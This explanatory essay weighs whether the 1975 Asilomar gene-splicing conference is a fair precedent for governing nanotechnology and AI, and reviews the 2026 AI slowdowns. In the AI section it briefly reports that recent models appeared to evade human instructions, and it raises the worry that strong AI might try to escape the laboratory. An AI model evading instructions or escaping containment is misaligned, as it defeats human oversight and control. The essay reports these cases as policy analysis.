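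A later case came closer to harming other people. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University in St Louis pricked her finger through two pairs of gloves while injecting a mouse infected with a recombinant strain of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. She told nobody until she fell ill several days later. She recovered, but a mosquito that bit her in those first days could have passed the virus on.

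The researchers in both cases did not suffer the harm that biologists had feared in 1974. Tularaemia and chikungunya are dangerous in their natural form, whereas the signatories of the moratorium letter worried that splicing would make a harmless bacterium harmful, and nothing in these reports suggests that it did.

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, excerpted in the blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008), Berg wrote that scientists had done countless recombinant DNA experiments in 33 years "without reported incident". This is as inaccurate as Kurzweil's version. But Berg added that "as far as we know, none has been a hazard to public health", and that more careful statement still looks right for the period he was describing. The main uncertainty since then is whether the Covid-19 pandemic started in a laboratory, which people still dispute. If it started with an engineered virus, Berg's claim would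 not hold for the years since 2008.

### Inferring safety from a clean record

Even if recombinant DNA never harmed the public, it doesn't follow that the rules prevented harm. There may have been little to prevent.

A made-up example shows how little a clean safety record can settle. Suppose someone in 1975 considers three hypotheses equally likely and estimates, for each, the probability of no public harm over the following years if that hypothesis is true. If no harm appears, the updated probability of each hypothesis is its estimate divided by the sum of all three estimates.

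| Hypothesis (illustrative figures) | Chance of no public harm if true | Probability after no harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous but well contained | 90% | 45% |
| Never very dangerous | 99% | 50% |
| Dangerous and badly contained | 10% | 5% |

The clean safety record nearly eliminates the last hypothesis. It barely helps distinguish between the first two, because a clean record was likely under either. Kurzweil's case depends on the first, since he argues that rules can keep a dangerous technology safe.

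Other laboratory accidents give some reason to think that recombinant bacteria were less dangerous than the natural germs scientists studied. The Intercept notes that scientists are believed to have accidentally caused the 1977 influenza outbreak in the Soviet Union and China, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and that the first SARS virus is suspected of having escaped from Asian laboratories four times in 2003 and 2004. Natural germs escaped in the same decades that gene splicing was done, some of them probably from tighter containment than most gene splicing ever had. If recombinant bacteria had been comparably dangerous, one would expect some sign of it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the laboratories and organisms were different.

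### The risk-assessment experiments

Scientists could get better evidence by testing the hazard directly. In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, separately fed E. coli K-12 to human volunteers and found that it disappeared from the gut within about a week. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12 and the plasmids and viruses used with it. Fredrickson later regretted that the people who wrote the original Guidelines had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that anyone could make K-12 cause an epidemic.

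The best-known test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice in very small doses, so even slight transmission would be detectable. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned to put its DNA into *E. coli* and see whether mice exposed to the bacteria became infected. In May 1977 opponents sued to block the study, and NIH did not win the case until March 1978. The team then did the work in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and published the results in *Science* in 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with living bacteria carrying polyoma DNA in plasmids did not become infected. In a related test, some mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, but these viruses were many times less infectious than polyoma itself.

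Some hazard therefore remained, but putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it far less infectious. This counted against one of the main fears behind the moratorium, that a gut bacterium might become an efficient carrier of tumour viruses. But the test covered only one virus in one species, with weakened bacteria, so it couldn't show that every combination was safe.

NIH had already begun to relax the rules before the results were published. The revised Guidelines that took effect on 2 January 1979 exempted many experiments and reduced the containment required for others. NIH then revised the rules about every three months. In 1980 and 1981 it faced proposals to make the remaining requirements voluntary, which some of the Asilomar organisers supported. Fredrickson chose to keep the advisory committee and relax the rules further. By about 1982 there was little central oversight of ordinary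 laboratory work, and local committees handled most of the oversight that remained.

We learn more about how dangerous splicing was from the period after the rules were relaxed than from the clean record under strict rules. If containment had been preventing serious harm, harm should have become more likely as containment was reduced and the number of experiments grew. To continue the made-up example, suppose the chance of no public harm after the relaxation was 30 per cent if splicing was dangerous but had been well contained, 99 per cent if it was never very dangerous, and 10 per cent if it was dangerous and badly contained. When no harm appears in this second period either, the probability that splicing was never very dangerous rises from 50 to about 78 per cent, and the probability that it was dangerous but well contained falls from 45 to about 21 per cent.

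This reasoning works best for routine cloning in *E. coli* K-12. NIH exempted experiments because scientists had come to think them harmless, so we would expect them to prove harmless. Dangerous pathogens stayed under containment, and the original Guidelines had deferred some of the most worrying work. Those restrictions may have prevented accidents. NIH also never abolished the Guidelines. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a broader policy on biohazards, with comments due by 19 October.

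Low hazard probably explains the safety record of most gene splicing better than strict containment does. The biologists still deserve credit for taking precautions before they knew this, and for dropping them as evidence came in. But the record does not show that rules can control a technology that would otherwise cause disasters.

### The cost of caution

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the delay was at least partly a prudent response to reasonable concerns. This is one insider's estimate, and he doesn't explain how he reached it.

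Much of the delay came from how hard the rules were to change. Fredrickson says they clearly needed revision within six months of publication, but NIH had set no procedure for revising them, and the new version took until 1979. Scientists particularly resented having to get NIH's approval before changing a project already under way. Singer, who had helped start the process, was complaining by the beginning of 1979 that the rules were not being relaxed fast enough. Fredrickson also admits that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", since researchers had to do the experiments to find out whether they were dangerous.

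Strict rules did not always make the work safer. When Ullrich repeated his insulin experiment in 1977, he had to replace the plasmid pBR322 with a permitted one that Cook-Deegan judged less safe. NIH certified pBR322 that July.

Two or three years is a modest delay if the danger might have been serious. It looks larger by the standard Kurzweil applies to drug regulation, where he counts the deaths caused by each year's delay. He doesn't apply that standard to the recombinant DNA rules, although they held up the research that led to new medicines.

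### Compliance with the 1972 treaty

Joy's precedent has a much worse record of compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it run through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The treaty had no inspections or other system of verification. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

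Soviet weapons scientists also used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. This work resembled one of the two types of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Fredrickson's list of participants at Asilomar includes five Soviet scientists, but the conference had no power over what their government did in secret. Kurzweil overlooked this programme when he claimed in 2014 that there had been no intentional problems, though the programme was never under the Asilomar rules.

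The Soviet programme is a serious problem for Joy's argument. He presented biological weapons as a successful case of relinquishment, but one of the two superpowers had not relinquished them. The programme also lends some support to Kurzweil's view that banned work will continue underground. The American decision may still have been right, since Joy's reason for it did not depend on Soviet compliance. But the absence of biological war since 1972 is no better evidence for the treaty than the absence of an epidemic is for the NIH Guidelines. Governments may have held back because the weapons were hard to use or because they feared nuclear retaliation.

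Joy never thought that promises would be enough. He also wanted inspections and a duty on scientists to report violations, and the Soviet case shows why both would be needed. But he proposed to model his inspections on a regime for biological weapons that did not exist. Diplomats were still negotiating it when he wrote his essay in 2000, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which he also cites, does have inspectors and would have been a better model.

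His faith in whistleblowers has more support. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme, which had by then been violating the treaty for well over a decade.

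## Whether the precedent transfers to other technologies

Even if containment had prevented a disaster in the 1970s, other fields might not be able to copy the approach. The biologists who met at Asilomar had several advantages, only some of which they had created themselves.

### What made agreement possible in 1975

The field was small enough that eleven signatories could halt experiments everywhere and one meeting could settle the terms for resuming them. The signatories were also prominent. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) quotes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's remark that their names read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". She wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, to find out how closely Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI.

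Most of the researchers worked in universities and other public institutions and depended on government grants, so NIH could turn voluntary recommendations into conditions of funding. It had no such power over companies, though Grace found that they followed the Guidelines anyway. The scientists also had a reason to settle quickly. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) says they accepted restrictions because they feared harsher federal regulation.

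The hazard was manageable because researchers could contain the bacteria and test them. The weakened strains were hardier than their designers believed, but researchers could discover that too. The rules also dealt with accidents, and laboratory workers had a strong motive to obey them because they might be the first casualties. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that Berg thought Asilomar worked because the discussion kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address.

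### What the conference left out

The organisers kept the discussion narrow by taking biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, although one working group recommended a treaty against military uses. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright calls the conference "an inherently political event". She argues that its purpose was to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical applications. Baltimore told Grace that the participants were fully occupied with what was already possible, a more innocent explanation that could also be true.

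Most of the public was also absent from Asilomar. Blue and Hogan cite the scholar Ben Hurlbut's objection that a democracy should shape technologies by a shared view of the public good, not leave the job to people who stand to profit from them. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that scientific self-government wins acquiescence in the short run but breeds distrust later. Berg, by contrast, believed that scientists earned trust by raising the alarm about their own work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was evidently not reassured. It imposed its own ban on the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

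Commercial interests were already present, though few people at the conference knew how far they had advanced. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter asking colleagues to pause certain experiments, Stanford filed for a patent on their basic technique. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Berg knew about the application before the conference. Cobb describes Berg as horrified, and thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme.

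Stanford argued that holding the patent would protect safety by helping it control how people used the technique, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. A race to clone insulin followed, during which researchers in San Francisco breached the NIH Guidelines, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise the technique led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. The biologists reached their agreement just before large amounts of money were at stake, and that timing may have mattered as much as public funding did.

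Some organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference later doubted that it could be repeated. Many of them attended a reunion there in 2000, where participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer fitted. Opinions about biotechnology had become too polarised, assurances about containment had not calmed the public over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. In his 2008 *Nature* essay, Paul Berg advised publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

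### Genetics today

About 300 people from six continents attended the Spirit of Asilomar, a four-day meeting held at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, members of Indigenous communities and researchers from China, which had sent nobody in 1975. Cobb, who took part, says the participants had too many different interests to hold a single debate like the one in 1975. They drafted nearly thirty statements and called them "entreaties", so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. The organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of the participants supported.

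The meeting corrected much of what critics disliked about the 1975 conference, but it could not produce a comparable agreement. The wider guest list probably made agreement harder, since people who share a profession and want to resume the same experiments can more easily reach a near-unanimous vote. Participants still said little about research that tests how dangerous natural viruses could become, although the organisers had highlighted the subject.

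Containment also covers less of the field than it did. Greenfieldboyce (2025), reporting on the anniversary for NPR, describes plans for microbes that would live and reproduce outdoors, such as bacteria that repair cracks in cement. The 1976 Guidelines deferred any release into the environment. A rule that keeps organisms inside the laboratory does not help with products that have to work outside it, and one of Greenfieldboyce's interviewees suggested a separate set of safety levels. At the 2025 meeting, someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for measuring such risks and was told it did not.

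Mirror life is a closer parallel to 1974, because scientists again raised the alarm about something specific that their own field might make. Mirror organisms would be built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those found in nature. Dozens of leading researchers have warned that mirror microbes could be devastating because people would have no defence against them. The 2025 meeting discussed whether to ban the research or permit it under conditions, who should decide, and how anyone would enforce the decision. One entreaty rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable.

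The 1974 signatories expected the work to resume once they understood the hazard, and they had harmless strains to test. But the most direct test of a mirror organism would require making one. A moratorium that depended on that evidence might never end, or might end with the step it was meant to postpone. A lasting ban could cover mirror organisms but still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful against infections. That would be fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense, and Joy could have supported it too.

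### Nanotechnology

James Lewis and Martine Rothblatt have written about Asilomar-style rules for self-replicating machines. But nobody is known to have built a free-living nanomachine of the kind Drexler and Joy described, so neither their ideas nor the Foresight guidelines have been tested in practice.

Because such machines don't exist yet, no company depends on selling them, which is an advantage. But it also means nobody can match precautions to particular experiments, as biologists did in 1975. Grace looked for signs that the conference had prepared for dangers fifteen or more years away and found almost none. Baltimore told her that participants spent little time even on dangers five years off. Asilomar is therefore a poor precedent for writing rules decades before a technology exists, which is how Kurzweil used it for nanotechnology. The mirror-life debate would be a better precedent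 if it led to lasting limits.

### AI: Grace's comparison and the 2017 principles

Kurzweil offered little argument when he extended the precedent to AI in 2014. Grace comes closer to offering one in her study. She took six features that made AI safety work look unlikely to succeed and checked whether Asilomar had shared them. Four were broadly present: the risk was new, predicting it was complicated, most of the remedies were useful only if the risk was real, and there were few safe ways to learn from mistakes. Asilomar differed on the other two, since eminent scientists led the effort and the experiments they worried about were imminent, whereas in 2015 AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk and the dangers seemed distant.

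On both points, AI in 2026 resembles genetics in 1974 more than it did when Grace was writing. OpenAI's chief scientist was among the 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It reports that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

Her study also gives a reason for caution. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, it delays the disaster by only about a month. Asilomar's rules reduced risk without eliminating it, which is adequate when people can survive a failure. Kurzweil and Joy both feared technologies whose failure people might not survive.

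AI is also harder to contain. Unlike a weakened bacterium, strong AI might try to escape the laboratory, which is why Kurzweil made an exception of it in 2005. The AI systems of 2026 already give some grounds for this worry. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions recent cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions.

The most direct attempt to repeat Asilomar for AI was an invitation-only conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held at the same site in January 2017. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues. Thousands of people and organisations signed them, and they influenced later sets of AI principles. California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution.

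Blue and Hogan think the institute copied the worst parts of the 1975 model. In their view, the conference let technology developers set the agenda, kept the public out and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation. They also find the principles vague. One calls for "constructive and healthy exchanges" between researchers and policymakers, but doesn't define a healthy exchange or settle whether policymakers should be in harmony with the industry at all. The vagueness is the more damaging complaint for anybody who wants to repeat 1975, because no developer could have used the 2017 principles to decide whether to train a particular model, whereas a biologist could look up whether monkey DNA needed a P4 laboratory.

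The order of events was different too. Biologists paused experiments first, then met, then wrote rules. In AI the principles came first, and the institute called for a six-month pause six years later, in March 2023. In the pause letter, it quoted its own principle that advanced AI should be planned for with "commensurate care and resources", and said that this was not happening.

### The slowdowns of 2026

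Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. But pausing development is harder than endorsing a slower pace. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example, and describes the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does.

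Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after internal safety tests. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation and announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps, and the July statement, differ from the moratorium of 1974 in important ways:

| | Who held back | From what | Who could enforce it | What would end it |
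|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | Two types of experiment | Nobody, beyond pressure from colleagues | An assessment of the hazards, or a way to stop the molecules spreading |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; it requests tools for slowing down | Governments, if the tools exist | Unspecified |
| OpenAI's shelved model, September 2026 | OpenAI | Releasing one model | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgment |
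| Amodei's waiting period, proposed November 2026 | All frontier companies, if it became law | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extended it |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress, in January at the earliest |

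In 1974 all the laboratories stopped the same work at the same time, so nobody fell behind a rival by complying. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone, on terms they set themselves. OpenAI's decision is more like a manufacturer refusing to ship a faulty product than a moratorium.

Amodei's proposals have more in common with the NIH Guidelines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to slow it down. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training as well as release. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also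 says companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the rules. Fear of lawsuits had helped to focus the scientists' attention at Asilomar in 1975. If Congress passed such a law, it would be stronger than anything the biologists faced, since NIH could only withhold money.

Anthropic's training delay is likely to have much less effect than the 1974 moratorium. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The expected effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Stopping the experiments in 1974 stopped the research itself, whereas a company that delays one training run can keep improving its methods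 with the models it already has.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the field barely slows, as one would expect in a collective action problem. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

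The waiting period would do more, because it would keep new models out of the research that produces their successors. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37 days if companies kept to it throughout. In his September essay, Amodei spoke of gaining "even an extra year or two". These projections are very uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin for his proposal to gain that much time.

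The biggest difference from 1974 may be how a pause would end. The biologists had questions they could answer in months or a few years, and a strain of bacteria to test. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. If he is right, the pause needed would be closer to relinquishment than to Asilomar, even if it is temporary in principle.

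### Commercial research and small groups

Joy wanted relinquishment partly because companies do much of the GNR research and small groups may be able to do it without large facilities. Both facts also count against Asilomar-style rules.

Commercial pressure weakens containment rules, but perhaps less than Berg feared. Companies followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, probably because complying was less of a burden than a lawsuit or a federal law would have been. Commercial pressure weakens relinquishment more, because a company can still sell its product under containment rules but gives up the whole market if it relinquishes the technology. Amodei will accept a six-week delay but not a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Joy would therefore have to persuade both companies and states to relinquish a technology at the same time.

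The NIH Guidelines worked through grants, university committees and inspected laboratories, and someone working alone or in a small group with private money may have none of these. A ban would be just as hard to enforce against such people once the knowledge was available. But they mostly use methods that larger laboratories developed. Asilomar-style rules let careful laboratories keep developing and publishing those methods, which eventually reach people who ignore the rules. Relinquishing the research early enough would leave those people less to copy. Joy has the better argument on this point, and Kurzweil partly conceded it when he joined Joy in objecting to the publication of the 1918 influenza genome.

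Frontier AI fits Joy's description less well than he expected. Training the most powerful models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies and governments can afford, so regulators know where to look. This makes both rules and relinquishment easier to enforce, but only before and during training, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

A single violator matters more when the possible damage is larger. If one laboratory in twenty ignores containment rules and an accident there would make a few people ill, the other nineteen have still made everybody safer. If an accident could kill millions, neither a rule nor a ban that only nineteen laboratories obey is good enough.
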